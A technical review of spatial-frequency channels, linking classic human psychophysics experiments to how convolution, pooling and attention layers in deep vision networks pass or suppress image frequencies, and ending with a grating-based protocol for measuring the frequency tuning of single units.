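# Spatial-Frequency Channels in Deep Vision Networks: Evidence, Methods and the Independence Assumption

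## Spatial frequency and the idea of independent channels

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness repeats across an image. The bars of a distant fence repeat at a high spatial frequency, while the shading across a plain wall changes at a low one. Since the late 1960s, many vision scientists have described human pattern vision as a set of filters, each tuned to a limited band of spatial frequency. In its classical form, the theory also holds that the filters work independently, so the signal in one does not affect the response of another. Deep vision networks also process coarse and fine structure in the same image. Most are either convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image, or vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process all the patches together. As with human vision, researchers can ask whether a trained network contains filters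 for separate frequency bands and whether those filters work independently.

### Gratings, octaves and Fourier components

The standard stimulus is a grating, a pattern of stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. A light bar and the dark bar next to it make one cycle. A grating's contrast is the difference between its highest and lowest brightness, divided by twice the mean. It ranges from 0 for uniform grey to 1 for stripes whose darkest points are black.

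Networks take pixels as input, so the units of spatial frequency are cycles per image or cycles per pixel. For a common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, dividing cycles per image by 224 gives cycles per pixel. The finest grating these pixels can represent alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, which gives 112 cycles per image, or 0.5 cycles per pixel. This maximum is the Nyquist limit. Sampling a finer pattern onto the same pixels produces a false, coarser pattern, an error called aliasing. In the table below, frequency doubles from each row to the next, an increase of one octave.

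| Cycles per image | Cycles per pixel | Pixels per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.031 | 32 |
| 14 | 0.063 | 16 |
| 28 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 56 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 112 | 0.5 | 2 |

Human experiments measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, because the size of the bars on the retina depends on how far away the screen is. Converting cycles per image to cycles per degree therefore requires a viewing distance. If a 224-pixel image spans 8 degrees, 28 cycles per image is 3.5 cycles per degree. Octaves are the natural unit for comparing the bandwidths of human and network filters because they express ratios, so a filter one octave wide in cycles per degree is also one octave wide in cycles per pixel.

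Gratings earn their place in these experiments because any image is a sum of them. The components differ in frequency, orientation, amplitude and phase (the position of the bars). For an image of $N \times N$ pixels with brightness $I(x,y)$, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds them:

$$F(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} I(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}$$

The indices $u$ and $v$ count cycles across and down the image. The size of the complex number $F(u,v)$ gives the component's strength, and its angle gives the phase. The distance $r=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ is the component's spatial frequency, regardless of orientation. In ordinary photographs, most of the power is at small $r$.

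A square wave, with hard-edged bars in place of smooth ones, shows how the sum works. If the bars depart from the mean by 1 in each direction, the wave equals

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin\theta+\tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\theta+\tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5\theta+\dots\right)$$

The component with the same period as the wave is the fundamental, and the rest are harmonics. A square wave of 7 cycles per image contains gratings of 7, 21, 35 cycles and so on, each weaker than the last. Filtering an image means multiplying its Fourier components by chosen weights and adding the results. A low-pass filter that removes everything above 14 cycles turns this square wave into a sine grating with an amplitude $4/\pi$ times that of the original. A high-pass filter with the same cutoff removes the fundamental and leaves a pattern concentrated at the edges of the bars. A band-pass filter keeps only the components between two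 cutoffs.

The boundary between "low" and "high" frequencies is a convention, and conventions differ enough to cause problems. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) divides the range from zero to $N/2$ into three equal parts, with boundaries at about 37 and 75 cycles per image for a 224-pixel image. In octaves, however, the low band (1 to 37 cycles) spans more than five, the middle band one, and the high band a little over half of one. A result about "low frequencies" under this scheme therefore covers most of the range that a vision scientist would split into several channels.

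### Three things called a channel

Programmers use "channel" for a feature map, the output of one convolutional filter applied across the whole image. A feature map may respond to a colour, or to an edge at almost any scale, so a channel in this sense need not correspond to a particular range of spatial frequencies.

In vision science, a channel is a tuned filter. *Beyond multiple pattern analyzers modeled as linear filters* (Graham, 2011), a review of 25 years of work on human pattern vision, uses "unit" for the abstract counterpart of a single neuron and "channel" for a set of units that are alike in some respect, such as units that prefer the same orientation but sit at different positions. A convolutional feature map has this layout, because the network applies one filter at every position. Some feature maps may therefore also be channels in the vision scientist's sense, but only measurement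 can establish which. The name "frequency channel" fits a unit or group of units that responds mainly to one band of spatial frequency.

The word "channel" is also used in studies of recognition. An experimenter adds visual noise to one frequency band at a time and looks for the band where noise most impairs an observer's ability to name objects or letters. That band is the observer's recognition channel. It describes behaviour rather than the observer's filters, since a person with filters for every band could still show a narrow recognition channel if the task needed only one of them.

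### The evidence for separate filters

Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, tested whether sensitivity to sine gratings could predict the visibility of other patterns. They displayed gratings on a cathode-ray tube and, with themselves as the two subjects, adjusted the contrast until the stripes were only just visible. Sensitivity to sine gratings peaked at a few cycles per degree and fell steeply above that. In a square wave of high enough frequency, the higher harmonics should therefore be too faint to affect detection, and visibility should depend only on the fundamental. The fundamental has $4/\pi$ times the amplitude of a sine grating with the same contrast as the square wave, so sensitivity to the square wave should be higher by that factor, about 1.273. The measured ratio for one subject was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025.

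A single broad filter could also explain that agreement, because its falling response at high frequencies would weaken the harmonics too. A grating whose light bars take up only a tenth of each cycle is a harder test of the single-filter explanation, because its first few harmonics are nearly as strong as its fundamental. Campbell and Robson calculated that if the visual system were a single broad filter followed by a device that detects the highest peak in the output, the harmonics would start to help detection at frequencies considerably above 6 cycles per degree. In the measurements, they made no difference until the frequency dropped below about 6.

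The paper's best-known result is that a fundamental many times above its detection threshold did not change the visibility of a grating's higher harmonics. Campbell and Robson switched the screen back and forth between a sine grating and a square wave, with the contrasts set so that both had the same fundamental. The subject raised both contrasts together until he noticed the switch. If a separate mechanism detects the third harmonic, he should notice the switch at the contrast where that harmonic would become visible by itself. The third harmonic has three times the frequency and a third of the amplitude of the fundamental, so the predicted curve is the curve of sine-grating thresholds shifted by a factor of three along each axis, with no free parameters. The shifted curve matched the data. At 8 cycles per degree, the two gratings looked identical until their contrast reached about 40 times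 the detection threshold. The result was the same for a saw-tooth grating, which has a second harmonic. At 11 cycles per degree, the subject could tell it from a sine grating at 0.99 times the contrast at which the second harmonic reached its own threshold, with a standard error of 0.03.

Campbell and Robson proposed that the visual system contains many detectors, each preceded by a filter that passes only a narrow range of spatial frequencies. The human contrast sensitivity curve would then be the envelope of many narrower curves.

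Researchers used adaptation to look for the narrower curves. After staring at a high-contrast grating, an observer needs more contrast to see a faint one. Blakemore and Campbell (1969) reported a temporary fivefold rise in threshold, confined to a band just over an octave wide around the adapting frequency. Recordings from single cells were consistent with this result. De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982) measured the tuning of cells in the striate cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, and concluded that these cells might best be considered two-dimensional spatial filters, selective for both frequency and orientation.

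Graham and Nachmias (1971) pointed out in *Detection of Grating Patterns Containing Two Spatial Frequencies* that none of this establishes independence. Channels that adapt separately could still pool their outputs before the observer decides whether a pattern is there. Graham and Nachmias also noted that detection thresholds for square waves and similar patterns distinguish a one-filter model from a many-filter model only at low frequencies, where Campbell and Robson's data fit neither model well.

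Their own experiment used a compound of two gratings, one of frequency $f$ and the other of frequency $3f$. In one version the peaks of the coarse grating fell on peaks of the fine one (peaks add); in the other they fell on its troughs (peaks subtract). Suppose that each component on its own is exactly at threshold. If a single filter passes both, its output is their sum. With peaks adding, $\cos\theta+\cos 3\theta$ reaches 2, so the observer could halve the contrast of both components and still see the pattern. With peaks subtracting, $\cos\theta-\cos 3\theta$ never gets past 1.54, so the pattern should need about 30 per cent more contrast than the peaks-add version. Separate filters make a different prediction. No filter passes both components, so phase cannot matter, and the pattern becomes visible when one component reaches its own threshold. Write $C_f$ and $C_{3f}$ for the component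 contrasts when the compound is just visible, and $C_f^0$ and $C_{3f}^0$ for the thresholds of the components alone. For the peaks-add compound the two models then say:

$$\text{one filter:}\quad \frac{C_f}{C_f^0}+\frac{C_{3f}}{C_{3f}^0}=1 \qquad\qquad \text{separate filters:}\quad \max\left(\frac{C_f}{C_f^0},\frac{C_{3f}}{C_{3f}^0}\right)=1$$

Graham and Nachmias ran the comparison at lower frequencies, from 0.9 to 6.3 cycles per degree, with three balances between the components. In 24 of 27 pairs, the threshold did not differ significantly between the two phases. Non-significant differences are weak evidence by themselves, but the experiment could also reject the rival single-filter model. In 13 of the 15 pairs for which that model predicted a gap of at least 30 per cent, the measured gap was significantly smaller than that. Every peaks-add compound needed more contrast than simple summation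 predicts.

This is a direct test of whether one band contributes to detection independently of another, but only for components more than an octave and a half apart. Graham and Nachmias cite a related study by Nachmias, Sachs and Robson (1969), in which components were detected independently when their frequencies differed by a factor of two or more, but not when they differed by a factor of 1.25, about a third of an octave.

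### The evidence against strict independence

The theory itself implies that the channels are not fully independent. Campbell and Robson wrote that their independence "cannot, of course, really be complete", because a filter that adds up light over a limited stretch of the retina cannot respond to an arbitrarily narrow band of frequencies. Neighbouring filters therefore overlap, and a grating whose frequency falls in the overlap drives both. Two later experiments are stronger evidence against independence, because they showed effects between bands too far apart for overlap to explain.

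Tolhurst (1972), in *Adaptation to square-wave gratings*, first confirmed the standard account. Adapting to the fundamental raised the threshold for a square wave as much as it raised the threshold for the fundamental itself, and adapting to the third harmonic left the square wave's threshold unchanged. He then had observers adapt to the square wave. If the channels were independent, the third harmonic in the square wave should have reduced its channel's sensitivity as much as the same harmonic shown alone, but it reduced it less. Tolhurst proposed that, during adaptation, the channel that responds to the fundamental inhibits the channel that responds to the harmonic, which is then less active and loses less sensitivity.

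Henning, Hertz and Broadbent (1975) exploited a gap between the period of a pattern and the frequencies that it contains. Take a fine grating and let its contrast wax and wane slowly across the screen:

$$(1+m\cos 2\pi f_0x)\,\cos 2\pi(5f_0)x$$

The modulated pattern repeats at the low frequency $f_0$ but has no component there. It consists of the fine grating at $5f_0$ and two weaker ones at $4f_0$ and $6f_0$. *Seminar*, Gohlke's university handout on the experiment, lists a fine grating of 9.5 cycles per degree, side components near 7.5 and 11.4, and a slow modulation of 1.9. Observers saw the modulated grating in one interval and the plain one in another, and had to say which was which. Laying a simple grating of 1.9 cycles per degree over both intervals clearly changed how well they could do this, although the nearest component of the test pattern was about two octaves away. Independent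 filters about an octave wide could not produce this effect.

A compound of high frequencies can also mask a single low one. *Masking by spatially-modulated gratings* (1983) reports that maskers with components at 8.8, 11 and 13.2 cycles per degree altered the visibility of a grating at 2.2 cycles per degree, and that the size of the effect depended strongly on the relative phase of masker and signal. Unmodulated high-frequency maskers had no phase-dependent effect.

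The implications of these results for the channels depend on where the interaction arises. The 1983 paper proposes that it comes from a distortion early in vision. If the eye's response to light is nonlinear, it behaves partly like a squaring device, and squaring the modulated grating above produces a genuine component $m\cos 2\pi f_0x$ that was absent from the screen. That component then adds to a low-frequency signal or cancels it, depending on phase. On this account the filters could still be independent, each faithfully passing its own band of an already distorted image. According to Gohlke, however, the 1975 results were not enough to establish a logarithmic distortion, which should also produce large interactions between simple gratings.

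The alternative places the nonlinearity after a first set of filters. Graham counts the 1975 paper among the earliest suggestions of this arrangement, now called filter-rectify-filter. Small filters respond to the fine stripes, a rectifying step makes their negative responses positive or sets them to zero, and a second, larger filter responds to the slow rise and fall of fine-scale contrast. If low-frequency gratings and fine-scale modulation both feed the stage that makes the decision, a band-by-band account of detection fails even though every first-stage filter is narrowly tuned. This possibility is especially relevant to convolutional networks because they also alternate filtering with rectification.

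### Why independence survived near threshold

The idea of independent channels remained in use after these experiments because it kept predicting the results of others. Graham recalls that by 1985 there were hundreds of papers on patterns near threshold contrast, and that a model with separate filters and a very simple decision rule accounted for their results in quantitative detail. She calls that success "almost magical", given how much of the brain the decision rule had to represent. She suggests that a barely visible pattern raises only a few filters above their resting level. Later stages then receive so little information that a simple rule may be close to the best they can do, and the results reveal the filters as if the rest of the visual system were transparent. Even near threshold, she notes hints of inhibition between filters. For patterns well above threshold, any decision rule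 that fitted the data was either very complicated or very vague, and theorists added further processes, including divisive normalisation, in which the pooled activity of many units scales down the response of each.

Weak stimuli can also make channels appear independent because interactions between gratings may shrink faster than the responses themselves as contrast falls. Suppose, for example, that the response to total contrast $c$ is $c+c^2$, and that two gratings of contrast $c$ are presented together. Their linear contributions sum to $2c$, and the squared term adds a cross-product of $2c^2$ that belongs to neither grating alone. The cross-product is therefore a fraction $c$ of the linear part, which is 1 per cent at a contrast of 0.01 and 30 per cent at 0.3. The most sensitive observer in Graham and Nachmias's study could detect a grating at a contrast of 0.0044, where an interaction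 this small would be lost in measurement error. Testing a network only with faint gratings could make its channels appear independent for the same reason.

The human work thus leaves three separate claims to test in networks: that single units are tuned to bands of spatial frequency, that the network as a whole relies on some bands more than others, and that it processes the bands independently. A unit's responses to gratings can show that it is tuned, but not that the network uses it, since later layers may ignore its output. Reliance is measured at the network's output. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that image classifiers are consistently more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, in a pattern that varies with the dataset, the training method and the architecture. This does not establish that the network has channels, because one broad filter with a sloping response would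 also give it a preferred band. Testing independence requires an experiment that varies two bands together, as Graham and Nachmias did with $f$ and $3f$, and compares the joint effect with the one predicted from the separate effects. Any difference is the interaction term. A network could have sharply tuned units and rely strongly on one band and still fail that test, for example by multiplying the output of a coarse filter by that of a fine one.

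## How convolution, pooling and attention pass or block frequencies

Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights, called the kernel. At every position in the image, the layer multiplies the pixels under the kernel by its weights and adds up the results. The weights determine which frequencies get through. On a single row of pixels, for example, the kernel [1, 2, 1]/4 replaces each pixel with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Where brightness changes slowly, the three pixels are almost equal, so the output is almost the same as the input. In the finest possible grating, the pixels alternate between +1 and −1, so the output at a light pixel is (−1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0 and the grating disappears. The kernel [−1, 2, −1]/4 instead turns a uniform region into 0 and leaves the grating at full strength, because (1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.

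A sine grating that enters any linear filter comes out as a grating of the same frequency, with only its amplitude and phase changed. The gain is the factor that multiplies the amplitude, and the gain at every frequency makes up the filter's frequency response. At a frequency of $f$ cycles per pixel, the Fourier sum of the weights gives it:

$$H_{\text{low}}(f)=\tfrac14\left(e^{-2\pi i f}+2+e^{2\pi i f}\right)=\frac{1+\cos 2\pi f}{2}\qquad\qquad H_{\text{high}}(f)=\frac{1-\cos 2\pi f}{2}$$

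| Cycles per pixel | Gain of [1, 2, 1]/4 | Gain of [−1, 2, −1]/4 | Gain of one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two gains add up to 1 at every frequency because the second kernel is the identity kernel, [0, 1, 0], minus the first. Subtracting a blurred copy of an image from the original is therefore a high-pass filter.

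The last column shows the effect of stacking two layers. Their gains multiply because the second layer scales whatever amplitude the first has left. Here the product is $\tfrac14\sin^2 2\pi f$, a band-pass filter that peaks at 0.25 cycles per pixel, or 56 cycles across a 224-pixel image. It falls to half its peak at 0.125 and 0.375 cycles per pixel, which gives a bandwidth of about 1.6 octaves. Ten copies of the low-pass kernel in a row leave about a thousandth of the amplitude of a grating at 0.25 cycles per pixel. These products hold only while the layers are linear. Most convolutional networks put a rectifier between convolutions, and rectifiers create frequencies that their input did not contain, so multiplying the responses of a trained network's kernels does not give the response of the whole network.

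### Pooling and patch embedding

Average pooling replaces a small block of values with their mean. For a block of two pixels, the gain at frequency $f$ is $\cos \pi f$, which is 1 at zero frequency, 0.71 at 0.25 cycles per pixel and 0 at 0.5. Fine gratings lose the most because their light and dark bars fall inside the same block and cancel. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in the block, is nonlinear, so it has no frequency response of this kind.

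Networks use pooling to keep their output nearly the same when an object moves slightly, and this aim favours low frequencies. A one-pixel shift moves a grating with a 32-pixel period by only 1/32 of a cycle, but it moves the finest grating, which has a two-pixel period, by half a cycle and so swaps its light and dark bars. A layer whose output barely changes under one-pixel shifts therefore cannot preserve the positions of the finest bars. Pooling layers usually also keep only one value per block, so any fine pattern that survives the averaging causes aliasing.

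A vision transformer begins with a patch embedding, which turns each patch of the image, commonly a square 16 pixels wide, into a list of numbers called a token. Each number is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels, with learned weights, so for patches of this size the embedding is a convolution with a 16 × 16 kernel that moves 16 pixels at a time. Each dimension of the token has its own kernel, and a kernel with striped weights responds most to gratings that match its stripes. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, the early kernels of trained convolutional networks largely resemble oriented band-pass filters, and the embedding kernels of trained vision transformers also have oriented structure, spread over a wider area.

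### Attention as an average over tokens

After the embedding, self-attention combines information across tokens. For each token, the layer computes a score for every token in the image, including that token. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which are linear transformations of the tokens. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters.

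Averaging makes tokens more alike. Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 1, and each token's new value is 0.7 times its own value plus 0.3 times the other's. The new values are 2.4 and 1.6. The mean is still 2, but the difference has shrunk from 2 to 0.8, which is 0.4 times its original size. After five such layers, the difference is about 0.02.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved a general version of this. Let $A$ be the matrix of attention weights and $z$ the values of one feature across all tokens. Split $z$ into its mean over the tokens, $\mathrm{DC}[z]$, and everything else, $\mathrm{HC}[z]$. Then for any softmax matrix,

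$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert \mathrm{HC}[A^t z]\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{DC}[A^t z]\rVert}=0$$

They use this limit as their definition of a low-pass filter, which is looser than the usual one. "High frequency" here covers every departure from the mean, including a gentle gradient from one side of the image to the other. The theorem is also about endless repetition and leaves open what one layer does. For a single layer with $n$ tokens, Wang and colleagues give an upper bound:

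$$\lVert \mathrm{HC}[AXW_V]\rVert_F\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\lVert W_V\rVert_2\;\lVert \mathrm{HC}[X]\rVert_F$$

Here $X$ holds the tokens, $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the value vectors, and $\alpha$ is the largest attention score in absolute size. The square root is 1 when all scores are zero and rises towards $\sqrt n$ as they grow. With 196 tokens, $\sqrt n$ is 14, so the bound guarantees shrinkage for all scores only if the norm of $W_V$ is below 1/14. A single attention layer can increase the variation across the grid, for example when one token differs from all the others and half the tokens copy it.

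In *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction*, Chen, Gu and Fu (2025) treated each token's attention weights as a kernel over the grid. Because the weights add up to 1, the gain at zero frequency is exactly 1. At any other frequency, the sum multiplies the weights by complex numbers that point in different directions, so the terms partly cancel and the gain is below 1. Their proof does not show that the gain falls steadily as frequency rises. For example, if a token divides almost all its attention equally between itself and the token two places to the right, the gain is close to $|\cos 2\pi f|$, with $f$ in cycles per token. This gain is near zero at 0.25 and back near 1 at 0.5, the highest frequency on the grid.

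Chen and colleagues extend their analysis from one layer to many by multiplying the gains, and conclude that everything except zero frequency decays exponentially. This assumes that each layer applies one fixed filter at every position. In a real layer, each token has its own weights, which depend on the image, so softmax could make frequency bands interact. Both the calculation and the accompanying experiment also leave out the other parts of a transformer. In the experiment, a stack of 12 pure attention layers lost nearly all its high-frequency content.

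### What residual connections and MLP layers change

Transformers use residual connections to add each attention layer's input to its output. Wang and colleagues showed that this can stop the variation between tokens from shrinking to zero. They still considered its dilution "inevitable", arguing that the extra components amplify the mean and the variation by the same factor.

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that it is avoidable. With a residual connection the update is

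$$X_\ell = X_{\ell-1}+A\,X_{\ell-1}W_VW_{\text{proj}}$$

where $W_{\text{proj}}$ is a second learned matrix that acts on the output of the head. Return to the two tokens, for which attention multiplies the mean by 1 and the difference by 0.4, and suppose the learned matrices multiply the feature by $\lambda$. The whole layer then multiplies the mean by $1+\lambda$ and the difference by $1+0.4\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the factors are 1.5 and 1.2, and the tokens become relatively more alike. If $\lambda$ is −0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.8, so the difference grows relative to the mean. At $\lambda=-1$ the layer subtracts the average from the original, which is how [−1, 2, −1]/4 arises from [1, 2, 1]/4. A softmax can only average, but an attention layer with a residual connection can sharpen if training gives it negative weights.

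Dovonon and colleagues also analyse a simplified transformer, with the same attention matrix and weights at every layer and no layer normalisation or MLP layers. They therefore measured trained models as well. Features became smoother with depth in four transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but less smooth in a small one trained on CIFAR, a set of much smaller pictures. Smoothing is common in trained vision transformers, but the architecture does not force it.

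An MLP layer is a small network that transforms each token separately, but it can still amplify the high frequencies of the token grid by increasing the differences between tokens more than their mean. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) measured the ratio of the amplitude at the highest grid frequency to the amplitude at zero frequency, layer by layer, in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The MLP layers raised this ratio. Attention almost always lowered it, but raised it in the early layers.

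Lee, Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer*, later found the same overall trend. They measured a decline with depth in the high-frequency amplitude across tokens, which was slower in the early layers, where tokens mostly attend to their neighbours. They also added noise to the quarter of tokens they identified as contributing most to the high frequencies, and this reduced accuracy more than adding noise to the quarter contributing least. However, they chose the tokens by average attention weight minus a constant, which ranks tokens by how much attention they receive. Noise on the tokens that other tokens draw on most would be expected to do more harm, whatever their frequency content.

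### Frequency across tokens and frequency in the image

The smoothing takes place on the grid of tokens, where frequency is a different quantity from frequency in the image. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that transformers lose fine details and textures therefore does not follow from the smoothing.

A pattern's spatial frequency in the image can differ greatly from its frequency across the token grid. Cutting a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of tokens. A grating of 56 cycles per image has a period of four pixels, so each patch holds exactly four cycles and all the patches are identical. Until the network adds position information, all 196 tokens are also identical, and the grid contains only zero frequency. A grating of 7 cycles per image has a period of 32 pixels, or two patches. If its bars line up with the patches, the tokens alternate between light and dark,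 which is the highest frequency the grid can represent. An attention layer that replaced every token with the mean of all tokens, the most severe smoothing possible, would remove this alternation but leave the tokens from the 56-cycle grating unchanged.

| Grating in the image | Pattern on the token grid | After complete averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 56 cycles per image (fine) | Constant | Unchanged |
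| 7 cycles per image (coarse) | Alternates from token to token | Gone |

The low-pass layer has removed the coarse grating and kept the fine one. In most cases the separation is less clean. A grating of 57 cycles per image does not fit the patches exactly, and aliasing turns it into a slow variation of one cycle across the grid. The details in a photograph also differ from place to place, so averaging across tokens makes their locations less precise. Still, a token's dimensions can carry fine image detail, and smoothing across tokens need not remove it. To find out whether the detail is lost, an experimenter has to vary the frequencies in the image and examine what the tokens still contain. *Beyond Compression* (2026) likewise examines at which layers access to the image's frequencies changes, and whether the change is larger than a reduction in the number of dimensions would cause.

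Restoring variation across tokens improves some models. Chen and colleagues added a high-pass branch, made by subtracting attention from the identity, and a stage that reweights frequency bands. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 42.9 to 44.3 per cent on ADE20K, a dataset for labelling every pixel of a scene. But this task requires different labels for neighbouring patches, so it depends on differences between tokens regardless of which image frequencies produced them.

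The same ambiguity affects work on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) removes the highest frequency band from the grid of visual tokens inside the language model. In one of the designs it compares, performance drops most on reading text and charts. This supports the idea that reading needs variation between tokens, since letters change from one patch to the next, but it doesn't show which image frequencies reading needs. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) maps how much attention a question directs at each patch, computes the map's spectrum, and interprets its high frequencies as attention to fine detail. However, when attention falls on a single patch, the spectrum is flat whether that patch contains fine stripes or plain sky.

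A third usage of "frequency" is not spatial. The layer analysis in *SpectralKD* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the Fourier transform along the feature dimensions at each position. The order of these dimensions is arbitrary. Shuffling them and rearranging the next layer's weights to match would change the spectrum but not the network's output.

### Attention heads differ

Proofs about softmax apply to every head, but trained heads attend in very different ways. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *AttentionViz*, a tool that plots a head's query and key vectors so that patches with high mutual attention usually lie close together. They applied it to a transformer with 32-pixel patches and 144 heads, and gave the transformer images of sinusoidal patterns that varied in frequency and orientation. In the plot for one head, the patches were spread out by frequency along one axis and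 by orientation along the other. In images of concentric circles, patches attended to others with similar curvature.

For this head to separate the patches, the tokens must carry information about the spatial frequency inside each patch. If the head mostly averages patches that contain similar stripes, it can smooth the grid heavily and still preserve the stripes' frequency. The head arranges patches of many frequencies and does not respond to one band, so it is not a frequency channel. The evidence is exploratory, because Yeh and colleagues found the head by browsing plots of a small number of images and did not remove it to see whether the network's answers changed.

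Other heads in the same model grouped patches by brightness or hue. Four heads in the first two layers linked each patch to its neighbour on the left, right, above or below. A head that copied only the left neighbour would shift the grid by one patch, which removes no frequencies. How much a head smooths therefore depends heavily on what it has learned.

### How training changes convolutional filters

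Training also changes the frequency content of convolutional kernels. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) compared the 3 × 3 kernels of VGG11, a network with eight convolutional layers, before and after training. They split each kernel into nine patterns ordered from low to high frequency and averaged the squared strength of each pattern over the layer. After training on CIFAR10, the kernels in layers 2 to 6 had become mainly low-frequency, but those in layers 1, 7 and 8 had not. After training on ImageNet, the kernels in every layer except the first had become mainly low-frequency.

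A kernel with nine equal weights computes a local mean, so these layers had partly learned to pool. To see how much the pooling mattered, Tomasini and colleagues randomly rewired the connections between feature maps in successive layers but left every kernel intact. They then measured how much small deformations of the image changed each layer's output, relative to the change caused by random noise. This ratio fell from layer to layer in the original network and still fell after the rewiring, but by less. Smoothing by individual kernels therefore accounts for part of the tolerance to deformation, and combinations of feature maps account for the rest. On CIFAR10, the two networks' ratios differed most at layers 1, 7 and 8, the layers whose kernels had not become low-frequency.

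These frequencies are also relative to each layer's own grid. Only the first layer acts on pixels, and it is the exception on both datasets. Its kernels can pick up fine detail that later layers carry forward in smoother maps. The response to noise shows how this can happen. Trained networks became more sensitive to white noise with depth, although averaging alone would make positive and negative noise cancel. Tomasini and colleagues attribute the increase to rectification, which removes negative values and leaves positive ones that accumulate as later layers pool them. Filter-rectify-filter models of human vision use the same sequence.

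These results seem to conflict with Park and Kim's summary that attention layers are low-pass filters and convolutions are high-pass filters. That summary is wrong as a statement about convolution in general, since convolving with [1, 2, 1]/4 is a low-pass filter. Park and Kim measured the spectrum of feature maps in a trained ResNet, a convolutional network, and found that high frequencies grew. Tomasini and colleagues measured kernels in a different network. Both findings may be correct, because rectifiers can add high frequencies to a feature map even when the kernels before them are smooth.

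### Convolutional networks and transformers on filtered images

Comparisons of whole networks avoid the ambiguity about grids, because the experimenter changes frequencies in the image itself. Three 2022 studies of ImageNet classifiers suggest that convolutional networks depend more on high frequencies than transformers do. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compared ViT-B, a standard mid-sized transformer, with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained with the same data augmentation. ViT-B was the most accurate on intact images, at 82.0 per cent against 79.8 for ResNet-50 and 81.6 for ResNet-101. It also did better than the ResNets on low-pass images, but worse on high-pass ones. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found that convolutional networks depend more on high frequencies, using low-pass filtering. Park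 and Kim added noise to one frequency band at a time, and high-frequency noise harmed ResNet more while low-frequency noise harmed the transformer more.

If the experiments in the first of these studies followed the printed formula for the low-pass mask, the filter did not remove all fine structure. The formula keeps a cross-shaped region of the spectrum, which would let through even the finest horizontal and vertical gratings. The intended region may have been a square.

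Bai and colleagues also found large differences among transformers. Three newer designs, with convolution-like operations or feature maps at several scales, matched ViT-B on low-pass images and beat it on high-pass ones. Training ViT-B to imitate a convolutional network raised its accuracy on intact images to 83.6 per cent, with most of the improvement at high frequencies. The augmentation method CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, helped most with low-pass images, while RandAugment, which applies random transformations, helped most with high-pass ones. They also trained ViT-B on images with small high-frequency perturbations designed to mislead it. This raised accuracy on intact images from 82.0 to 83.0 per cent and improved performance on high-pass images without changing the architecture.

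## Measuring the frequency tuning of single units with gratings

Filtered images show how a whole network's accuracy depends on frequency, but not whether its single units are tuned. To test for tuning, researchers present gratings of one frequency after another and record how strongly each unit responds, as physiologists do with neurons.

Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, give one of the most detailed protocols. Their networks predict the activity of neurons in the mouse's V1, another name for the striate cortex. For a network that takes 224-pixel images, a similar experiment could run as follows:

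1. Choose frequencies evenly spaced in octaves. Ten frequencies from 3.5 to 79 cycles per image, half an octave apart, cover most of the range. They stay below the Nyquist limit of 112, where the pixels can fall on the zero crossings of the grating and turn it into uniform grey.
2. Draw each frequency at several orientations, phases and contrasts, with the mean brightness fixed. Twelve orientations, eight phases and four contrasts bring the set to 3,840 images.
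3. Run the images through the frozen network and record each unit. For a convolutional feature map, record either the value at one position or the average over the map.
4. For each unit, keep the orientation that drives it best and combine its responses over phase into one number per frequency. These numbers form the tuning curve.
5. Fit a smooth function to the curve. The frequency at its peak is the preferred frequency, and its width at half height is the bandwidth.

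The simplest function to fit is a Gaussian in log frequency:

$$R(f)=R_0+A\exp\left[-\frac{(\log_2 f-\log_2 f_p)^2}{2\tau^2}\right]$$

Here $R_0$ is the baseline, $A$ the height of the peak above it, $f_p$ the preferred frequency and $\tau$ the spread in octaves. The bandwidth is $2\sqrt{2\ln 2}\,\tau$, or about $2.35\tau$. Lima and colleagues fit a difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a second Gaussian with its own centre and width. This function can fit a curve that falls faster on one side than the other or dips below the baseline.

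The method of combining responses across grating phases can change the measured tuning curve. A linear unit's response to a grating is $A\cos\phi$, where $A$ is the amplitude at that frequency and $\phi$ is the distance from the unit's preferred phase. The average over all phases is zero at every frequency, even if the unit is sharply tuned. The maximum over phase is $A$ and the root mean square is $A/\sqrt2$, so both preserve the shape of the tuning curve. Averaging also works if the response is rectified first, because rectification sets the negative half of the cosine to zero and the average becomes $A/\pi$.

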